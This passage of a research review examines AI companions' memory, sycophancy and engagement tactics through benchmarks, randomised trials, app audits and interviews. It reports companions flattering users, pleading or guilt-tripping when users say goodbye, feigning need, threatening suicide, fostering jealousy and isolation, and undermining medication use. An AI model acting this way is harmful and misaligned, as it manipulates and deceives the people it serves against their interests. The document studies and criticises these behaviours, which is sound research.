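The choice of memory system mattered most when notes conflicted with evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the notes in 15.7% of cases with simple retrieval and 98.0% with SuperMemory. The higher rate may reflect missing evidence rather than deference to the notes. When Xiang and colleagues traced errors on this task with Qwen3-8B, they found that SuperMemory had mostly failed to retrieve the evidence.

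PersistBench produced the most alarming figures. Of 18 models, the typical one failed about 97% of the sycophancy items, three failed all of them, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. But Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for combinations of notes and questions that make models fail, and they counted an item as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. The figures show that the weakness is widespread among models, but not how often it affects ordinary conversations.

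### Which fixes keep the useful notes

Withholding notes reduces sycophancy but can also keep models from using helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the notes that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%.

Warnings have a similar drawback. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, it usually handled conflicts with evidence better, but its scores on useful personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" made results worse overall. Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the notes. This stopped most irrelevant personal references, but GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose only from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no notes.

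More specific instructions worked better. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to write a prompt that tells the model to separate relevant notes from irrelevant ones and not to treat the user's opinions as fact. Of the prompts they tested, this one best balanced resisting sycophancy with using helpful notes.

Bensal and colleagues had the most success, by changing what the system stores. In one version they saved the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, and in another they saved a summary of the whole exchange. Both reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. In the example, the woman's profile would then include the companion's point about the manager's other targets. But this fix depends on the assistant having objected in the first place, so it wouldn't help if the companion had agreed with her for months.

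### Nobody takes the advice

No one in these tests is affected by a model's reply. The students in Jain and colleagues' study provided real conversations, but the ten conflicts belonged to strangers, and a model judged the advice. Most of the users in the other tests were invented. Because most tests score a single reply, the user has no chance to object, delete a misleading note or stop trusting a companion that always takes her side. She also can't become attached to it, so the tests provide no evidence about dependence.

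These tests also involve general-purpose models, mostly with memory that the researchers set up themselves. Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, because companies don't make them available to outside software. A companion app might be designed to use its notes about the user more cautiously, or to mention them as often as possible.

The scores also don't show whether a user is worse off. Wang and colleagues point out that adapting to someone's mood may be irrelevant in a factual answer but comforting in a companion, and their annotators' ratings of usefulness didn't closely follow the measured changes in behaviour. Researchers would need trials in which people talk to a companion to find out whether those with a more agreeable one make worse decisions or come to rely on it more.

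## Randomised trials with people

A randomised trial assigns companions by chance, so later differences between the groups are unlikely to come from the kind of person who chooses each companion. Two trials have varied the AI's memory, and others have varied how warmly a model behaves or how readily it agrees.

Kirk and colleagues ran the larger of the two memory trials between April and June 2025. They asked 2,028 British adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race, to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomised how strongly the model tried to form a bond, whether it had notes on earlier conversations, and whether the participant discussed their own life or British policy. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

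### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

The easiest way to make a model friendlier is to give it a written instruction, but a participant can undo that by asking the model to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the model's internal calculations, a method called steering. A language model passes text through many layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. From these they trained a single list of numbers, v. Adding v at one of the middle layers made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. During the trial, they changed that layer's numbers, h, to

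h′ = h + λv

Each participant used a version of Llama-3.1-70B with λ fixed at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it, and at 1 it was at its warmest. Steering was hard to override. When simulated users told a strongly steered model to act like a close friend or more like a tool, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

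Steering also changed how sycophantic the model was, which complicates the results. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but participants with a warmer model probably had a more agreeable one too.

Commercial models can be scored on the same scale. Of the 100 models the researchers scored, the median 2025 release behaved like the steered model at λ = 0.28. Most effects on participants peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest setting. Scores were trending upward across the 100 models, so typical products were moving towards the strength that affected people most.

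### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue with it). The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel driven back to a machine that stopped being fun long ago. Wanting a companion more while enjoying it less would be an early sign of dependence.

Kirk and colleagues had participants rate how engaging and likeable the model was after every conversation, on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, relationship-seeking models (those with λ above zero) scored 11 points higher for engagement than relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking models and came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout. A company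 that trains on users' reactions to brief first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model a month later.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended. This "separation distress" averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and faster with warmer models. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster with warmer models too. Kirk and colleagues find the combination troubling. Excitement also fades in good friendships, but friends normally come to understand each other better.

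Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, though. Most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access to the model, and people can be sad to finish an evening class without depending on it. So the researchers also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down, then letting them leave immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session.

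That result shows more clearly that attachment grows with repeated contact than that warmth affects it. The moderately warm model received the most goodbyes, but relationship-seeking models as a group did not receive significantly more than relationship-avoiding ones. Warmth had a clearer effect on whether people expected to seek AI companionship in future. Participants who had talked to relationship-seeking models rated themselves about 6 points more likely to do so. A single session had no such effect a month later.

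### One extra case in every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues also drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking and one for wanting, and sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

The 23.0% whose wanting rose as their liking fell are the group that the study describes as showing signals of dependency. It would be easy to read this as the share of people whom a bond-seeking AI makes dependent, but the figure covers all participants, including those whose model was cold. The effect of the model's behaviour is the difference between groups, which the study converts into the number of people who must meet a relationship-seeking model, in place of a relationship-avoiding one, for one more to show the pattern:

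number exposed per extra case = 1 / (risk with seeking − risk with avoiding)

There was one additional case of the pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking model showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding one. Most of the people who showed it with a relationship-seeking model would probably have shown it with either model.

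Talking about personal matters instead of policy also produced one extra case per 23 people. Having both a relationship-seeking model and personal conversations produced one extra case per 11 people compared with having neither, with implied rates of about 27% and 18%. This comparison is the most relevant to companion apps, which offer both.

The classification puts people in the dependency group too easily because it uses only the direction of each line, not its steepness. Wanting rose for two thirds of participants, partly because the final week was sad, so anyone whose enjoyment fell slightly was likely to be classed as dependent. This inflates the 23.0% more than it affects the comparison between groups, because everyone faced the same final week. The comparison is more reliable, and it is evidence of a modest early shift, far short of the harm to work, sleep or friendships that would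 mark serious dependence.

### No gain in wellbeing

Participants' mood was about 2.5 points better after a conversation with a relationship-seeking model than with a relationship-avoiding one, though this benefit shrank over the month. It did not show up in the questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact that participants completed before and after the trial.

The researchers combined those questionnaires into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between people given relationship-seeking models and people given relationship-avoiding ones was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.06. These narrow margins rule out all but very small average effects, good or bad, over four weeks.

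People who discussed their own lives finished the month with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. Compared with participants in the single-session trial, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore think the personal conversations more likely failed to help than did direct harm, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

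### What memory added

Half of the participants had a model with memory. After each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the participant had revealed, how they had felt and what the AI had advised, and the model received these summaries before later conversations. Participants whose model had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for those whose model did not.

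It had little effect on them. The table compares the effects of memory and of relationship-seeking behaviour, in points on the same 0–100 scales.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking versus avoiding | Memory versus none |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no significant effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | no significant effect |
| Helpful | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
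| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Memory had no effect on emotional or social health either. Its two clear effects were on what people thought the AI was, and both were much smaller than the effects of warmth. Most participants still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend, and most still believed AI is not really conscious.

Turkle feared that machines would deceive people into believing that someone was there. In this trial, a stored record of past conversations pushed people slightly towards that belief, but it didn't make them enjoy the company more.

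### Five days of relationship advice

The second memory trial reached a similar result with a different design. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, analysed 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a model about their relationships, including topics such as setting boundaries and showing appreciation. One group's model received summaries of the earlier sessions. Another's received a profile that Gemini had written from a long questionnaire on the participant's personality, habits and circumstances. A control group's model received nothing about the participant.

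Participants in all three groups felt closer to the model each day, by about 0.15 points. Averaged over the week, closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. People also found the model more competent and more useful over the week, regardless of personalisation. The personalised groups noticed that the model was using information about them, so the lack of effect doesn't mean that the personalisation failed.

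The published figures imply that the true difference in closeness between the memory and control groups lies between about −0.23 and +0.28 points. Five days of contact raised closeness by about 0.6 points. Memory could therefore have added up to nearly half as much without the trial detecting it, but a larger effect is unlikely.

Memory may have led people to reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues counted pieces of personal information in the transcripts, and the count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and about 0.25 with memory. Participants didn't seem aware of this, since those with memory rated their conversations as no more intimate than the others did. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the average count, 3.34 against 3.04, fell just short of significance. If the finding holds up, it matters commercially, because a companion with memory would collect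 more personal information without its users feeling that they had opened up.

The results on advice are harder to interpret. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice. The researchers suggest that people may resent a stranger who seems to know them. That could explain the result for the profile group, who largely caught up over the following days, but not for the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember yet. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that both personalised models had instructions on how to tailor their replies, and the instructions alone may have made the advice less welcome.

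By the end of the week, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had at the start. People in the profile group did not, and they were significantly more comfortable asking experts than the control group was. Akbulut and colleagues propose that a model working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person, whereas memory imitates the continuity of human conversation. But memory can't have caused the change, because the control group also became less comfortable and its model remembered nothing. The study also had no group that went without AI for the week, so some of the change may come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

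### Three weeks with a model that agrees

Sycophancy is also a form of adaptation, in which a model adopts whatever view the user has just expressed. It requires only the current conversation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of its effects, with 3,075 Americans.

In the longest study, researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic model, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three models were versions of GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even when not told to, the researchers made the neutral version by removing affirming language from its replies in a second step.

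None of the models kept information between conversations. Even so, people who used the sycophantic model felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral model did, and the feeling grew faster over the three weeks. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

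People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with others, and they felt no less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group, and a statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to this narrower gap. The effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. A one-off study with 592 people is consistent with this result. After a conversation with the sycophantic model, participants expected that making a friend or relative understand the same problem would take more effort, and they felt less need to discuss it further.

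This supports a version of Cowie's "lotus eater" problem in which people keep spending time with others but find their company slightly disappointing. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because the study found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups in time spent with others or in emotional wellbeing.

Users can't easily be relied on to choose a less flattering companion. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. This group was more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

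### Willingness to make amends

Flattery can also affect what people do after a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans that compared replies endorsing a person's conduct with replies disapproving of it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight exchanges.

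| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, cold or warm style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the endorsing replies with the disapproving ones. The effects were smallest in the live conversations about real disputes, where people could compare what the model told them with their own memories. One conversation still changed how willing they were to apologise or change their behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

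People rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to consult it again. The paper's title calls this promoting dependence, but intending to return after a single conversation is closer to customer satisfaction.

The comparison also makes the effect look larger than flattery alone would produce. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies that made people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues found weak evidence for this in a further experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral model did. Cheng and colleagues' figures may overstate the harm of a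 companion that only agrees and understate the benefit of one that raises the other person's side.

The first experiment also varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or plain and machine-like. This made no difference to people's judgement of the dispute. In the second experiment, participants trusted the adviser more if they thought it was a person rather than an AI, but its replies swayed them equally either way. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would therefore do little to protect them from its flattery.

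### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI is a useful check on these results because it found much less. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

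*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial and reports two patterns that seem to contradict this. People who used the chatbot longer had worse outcomes, and voice was associated with better wellbeing after adjusting for time spent. But the trial randomised only who got a voice, and participants chose how long to talk, so people who were already lonely may have talked for longer. Adjusting for time has a similar problem. If a voice keeps some kinds of people talking and bores others, voice users and text users who spent the same amount of time are no longer comparable.

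Fang and colleagues found no effect on dependence, which is hard to reconcile with the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. Sample size may be one reason, since Fang's study had about 330 people for each type of text or voice, while Kirk's had about 800 on each side of its main comparison. Another reason may be that an engaging voice changes how a model sounds more than what it tells people about its feelings or its interest in them.

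*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a smaller, 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Continuing to use a companion daily after a study ends is therefore poor evidence of a special attachment to it.

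### Why memory did so little

In these trials, notes about the user had little effect, while a warm manner and ready agreement, which require no notes, had more. These results give little support to the assumption, common in worries about adaptive companions, that a machine has more power over its user when it knows more about them.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that relationship-seeking creates an illusion of personalisation. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking models rated them 13.2 points more personalised than those with relationship-avoiding models did. A model that asks how someone is coping, and seems to care about the answer, can give the impression that it knows them. Real memory might then add less to that impression.

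The illusion is real, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Actual memory raised people's sense of being remembered by about 50 points, nearly four times as much as the illusion did. If feeling remembered were what made people attached to a companion, memory should have had the larger effect on how much they enjoyed it, but it had no effect. People seem to respond to signs that the model is interested in them, and accurate recall without warmth is a weak sign of interest.

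Users also supply most of the context a model needs. Someone who wants help with a quarrel begins by describing it, usually from their own side, and a sycophantic model can simply agree. That may be why participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study felt increasingly understood even though the model had no memory of earlier conversations. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but they have little to repeat in a ten-minute conversation on a set topic.

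The previous section's tests found that stored notes often make models more sycophantic, so memory might have been expected to have some of the same effects as flattery. The way Kirk and colleagues wrote their notes may have prevented this. Their summaries recorded the AI's advice as well as what the user had told it, and Bensal and colleagues found that keeping the assistant's side of a conversation reduces sycophancy. Commercial systems that save only the user's side could affect people differently. Akbulut and colleagues note that personalisation and sycophancy might compound each other's effects, and call for research on the combination.

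It is also unclear how far warmth and agreement have separate effects. Steering made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so some of the attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial may be a response to agreement. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied the two independently, and found that agreement made people more willing to return but a warm style did not. However, participants read only one prepared reply to an imaginary problem, which left little opportunity for warmth to have an effect. To separate the two, a trial would have to have people talk for several weeks with models that differ in warmth but disagree with them equally often.

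Memory may also have had a weak effect because nobody had trained these models to keep people talking or to win their approval during the trial. If the incentive argument is right, memory alone should do little. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that memory would be harmless in a product trained on its users' reactions.

### Short trials, paid volunteers and harmless models

Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted only four weeks. By the end, the model with memory could draw on about three hours of conversation at most, whereas some people use the same companion for years. Memory may matter more once it contains things that would take months to explain to a replacement, as the users who lost their customised Replikas in 2023 found. Panel studies of loneliness follow people for longer, but their participants choose their own companions.

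The participants in the repeated-session trials by Kirk, Akbulut and Ibrahim came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned bonuses for completing sessions. Payment makes it hard to study the behaviour that matters most for dependence. If people receive £12 an hour to return every weekday, a trial can't show whether they would have stopped by themselves, and a ten-minute session doesn't make anyone choose between the companion and sleep. Volunteers may also be less lonely than people who seek out companion apps. It is somewhat reassuring that Ibrahim and colleagues did not find stronger effects among people with weaker social networks.

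Researchers also tried to keep their models from doing harm. In a test with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they instructed it not to before the main trial. That was right for the participants, but it removed a behaviour that a company maximising engagement might have kept. Each model in these trials also followed the same policy with everyone in its group and did not learn from which users stayed longest. Experiments on farewell messages are closer to commercial practice, though each covers only the moment when a user leaves.

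The trials therefore did not test whether models target vulnerable users, and their averages would be a poor way to detect it. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model learned to mistreat the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 999 people had a model with memory, and 2% of them would be about 20 people. If memory had made each of those 20 people 30 points sadder at the end of the week, the group's average sadness would have risen by only 0.6 points.

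## Audits and diaries of companion apps

In the randomised trials, researchers chose the models and kept them from doing harm. To see how commercial companions behave, other researchers have posed as customers or asked real customers to share their conversations. These methods reveal behaviour that no ethics board would approve for a trial. But outsiders can't see the instructions, stored notes or training behind a reply, so they can seldom tell what caused it, including whether a manipulative reply was tailored to the user or is given to everyone.

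### Twelve hundred goodbyes

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just said they want to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations.

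The researchers then audited six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the customer. It exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. They repeated this 200 times per app, opening a new account or a fresh conversation each time so nothing carried over. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The examples below come from the paper and from the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

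| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Offering to show the user a new selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | Describing itself grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

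The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5%, and Flourish, a wellness app, in none.

Published averages for this audit differ. The five apps that used the tactics did so in 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. The paper's abstract gives 43% without explaining the difference. Without Chai, the other four apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI) average 43.4%, so the 43% may come from an earlier draft that left Chai out, but that is a guess. The abstract for De Freitas's April 2026 talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, gives "over one-third", which fits 37.4%.

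The audit shows how these apps respond to a new user. The companions had received only four messages from a fictitious customer, so they had almost nothing to adapt to. It would take a different audit to find out whether they plead more, or differently, with someone who has used them for a year.

The researchers think Flourish behaved differently because its makers designed it for wellbeing instead of retention. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in many ways. Chai is harder to explain by incentives, because it had the lowest rate of the five even though its developers had used reward models to keep users writing. Chai may have changed its training since 2023, and the researchers accessed it through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app. Still, the result is a reason not to infer how a companion behaves from what is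 known about its training.

### Eighty-two more seconds

De Freitas and his colleagues next tested whether the tactics work in preregistered experiments, whose plans they published before collecting data. In one, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five lines from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

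| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times, refers only to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line, in which Jessie said she wanted "to say one more thing". That line kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

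The multiple is large partly because the baseline is low. Jessie's neutral farewell wished people a calm and peaceful day, which needs no reply, while "one more thing" almost requires one. No group received a non-manipulative open question, such as when they would like to talk again, so the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving any exchange unfinished.

Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. People were also polite, as they would be to a human. One participant whose companion had just "grabbed" them by the arm offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

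Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which feelings could explain why people stayed. Curiosity helped explain all the effects of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every line, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick complaint and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers assigned the lines at random but not the feelings. However, a further experiment with 1,160 people supports the finding on curiosity. The fear-of-missing-out line raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, but didn't change how much people expected to enjoy continuing.

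In that experiment, the line worked equally well whether the conversation before the goodbye lasted five minutes or 15, so it doesn't need much of a relationship or any stored knowledge of the user. But a 10-minute difference is weak evidence of what a year would do, particularly for appeals to guilt, which the researchers had expected to have little effect on people who had only just met the companion.

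### Which tactics drive customers away

One objection to the incentive argument was that companies avoid manipulation because annoyed users leave. The table's last column supports this objection for three of the tactics. Lines about restraint or neglect raised people's wish to stop using the app by more than 24 points, and pressure to respond raised it by about 15.

The other two lines had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to leave the app, and one of them, "one more thing", kept people longest. A company that dropped every tactic that put customers off would therefore keep that line. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. His own results differ slightly, since participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, even though it didn't significantly affect whether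 they wanted to leave.

These ratings only roughly indicate the commercial cost. Participants read one message, once, from an app they had never used. Saying you would leave is easier than deleting a companion you have talked to for months, but users might soon tire of a companion that had one more thing to say every night.

### Sixteen people with AI partners

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, some for more than a year. The AIs included companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Thirteen of the participants also shared excerpts from their chats.

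Participants described companions that claimed to need them. One woman said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and didn't believe her when she swore she did. A man told ChatGPT he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life got busier or better, and he began to comfort it.

Companions also escalated relationships without being asked. One woman's romance began when an assistant ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it had just written, and it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner. Two women objected when their companions turned conversations sexual, but said the companions kept doing it.

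The worst case involved a woman on Character.AI who was talking to a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel she didn't know. He seemed a gentleman at first, but later called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he threatened to kill himself. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

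Some of these companions clearly used what they had learned about the user. Another woman's companion knew that she had a boyfriend, and when she visited his city, it sent her notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me".

But an app can tailor its pleas to each user without pleading more with some users than others. In this case the jealous messages were about the user's boyfriend, but a different user might have received just as many about her job or her sister. If the incentive argument is right, a companion will plead most with the people who give in. Chen and Hiniker's study has no comparison that could show this.

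The interviews can't show how common any of this is either. The researchers recruited on social media and contacted some people because they had posted about their AI relationships, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but the chats are better evidence that companions behave this way than that they were designed to.

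They recommend that companions match the level of intimacy a user shows instead of always trying to raise it. They call this designing for reciprocity, although a companion that followed the rule would still have no needs of its own. But it would adapt more closely to its user than the companions in the study, several of which ignored clear signs of discomfort.

### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

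Web designers have long used "dark patterns", tricks that get people to give up money, time or data against their own interests. One example is a countdown timer that makes shoppers afraid of missing a bargain. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a related group, relationship-based deceptive patterns, which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to benefit the product at the user's expense. These patterns rely on habits that friendships need, such as making up after a quarrel.

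*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, lists seven such patterns. Besides the romantic partners' chats, the paper draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults and on conversations a researcher held with Character.AI personas to see how the personas would behave.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Baiting | Accusing the user of secretly liking someone else |
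| Isolating | Offering to help a user get their parents to leave town |
| Manufacturing intimacy | "Blushing" at an ordinary remark |
| Endless coaxing | Telling a user with a curfew that a few more minutes won't hurt |
| Soliciting care | Asking the user to do chores to earn money for it |
| Excessive validation | Praising a user's habit of giving up as a strength |
| Gaslighting | Making a user doubt their need for prescribed medication |

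The definition depends on who benefits, which is the hardest part to establish. In the clearest example, a woman's AI boyfriend picked fights with her, which quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to make up with him. For several other patterns, Hiniker and colleagues describe how a company *could* earn money, such as by charging extra for a partner who shares secrets. It is hard to see what Character.AI would gain from a user who stops taking medication. Some of the examples may be safety failures with no commercial purpose.

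Hiniker and colleagues describe a likely next step in which companions choose a pattern to suit each user, provoking hot-tempered people and appealing to the sympathy of kind ones. The catalogue doesn't claim that companions already do this. Such appeals could work even on well-informed people. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, co-author of another catalogue of dark patterns in chatbots, told Karpas that almost all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

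### What an extra minute is worth

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) gives the fullest account of the business model. Most companion apps are free to start and charge for extras such as romantic content or better conversation. Muldoon and Parke argue that this produces an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which people come to an app because they are lonely, but the company can earn more if they stay lonely and keep using it. The title adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's phrase "cruel optimism", meaning attachment to something that promises fulfilment but obstructs it.

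They argue that constant affirmation makes the app a hard habit to drop. They also share Cowie's worry that companions will replace people, and Manzini and colleagues' worry about the developer's one-sided control. As an example of selling through attachment, they cite companions that sent users a voice message locked behind a payment, with a note that sending it felt "a bit intimate".

The investment firm Ark Invest estimates that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use, mostly from subscriptions, and that advertising might raise that fivefold. At the current rate, the 82 seconds gained by the most effective farewell are worth only about 0.07 cents. A subscriber who stays longer pays nothing extra, while the company pays for the additional computing. The company gains more if a user becomes attached enough to renew for another year, but nobody has measured whether manipulative farewells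 make that more likely.

The way an app earns money also doesn't neatly predict how often it manipulates users who say goodbye. When De Freitas and his colleagues ran their audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, the source of revenue that most directly rewards longer sessions. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of manipulation among the five apps that used it, but Chai had the lowest.

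*Cruel companionship* is a theoretical paper that explains why a company might want dependent users, but it doesn't show that any companion adapted to make someone dependent. The locked message could have gone to every customer. The paper's examples of targeting are Replika advertisements, which it says were aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma. Such targeting happens before the companion has learned anything about the user.

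### Telling reliance from overreliance

Checking whether a companion encourages dependence requires a way to recognise dependence in conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), from Georgia Tech, the University of Southern California and Zhejiang University, tried to provide one. They treat turning to an AI for emotional support as reliance, which may be harmless. They call it overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces a person's autonomy. From earlier research, they compiled 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and a separate list of 35 harms, so that they could check whether the two occur together.

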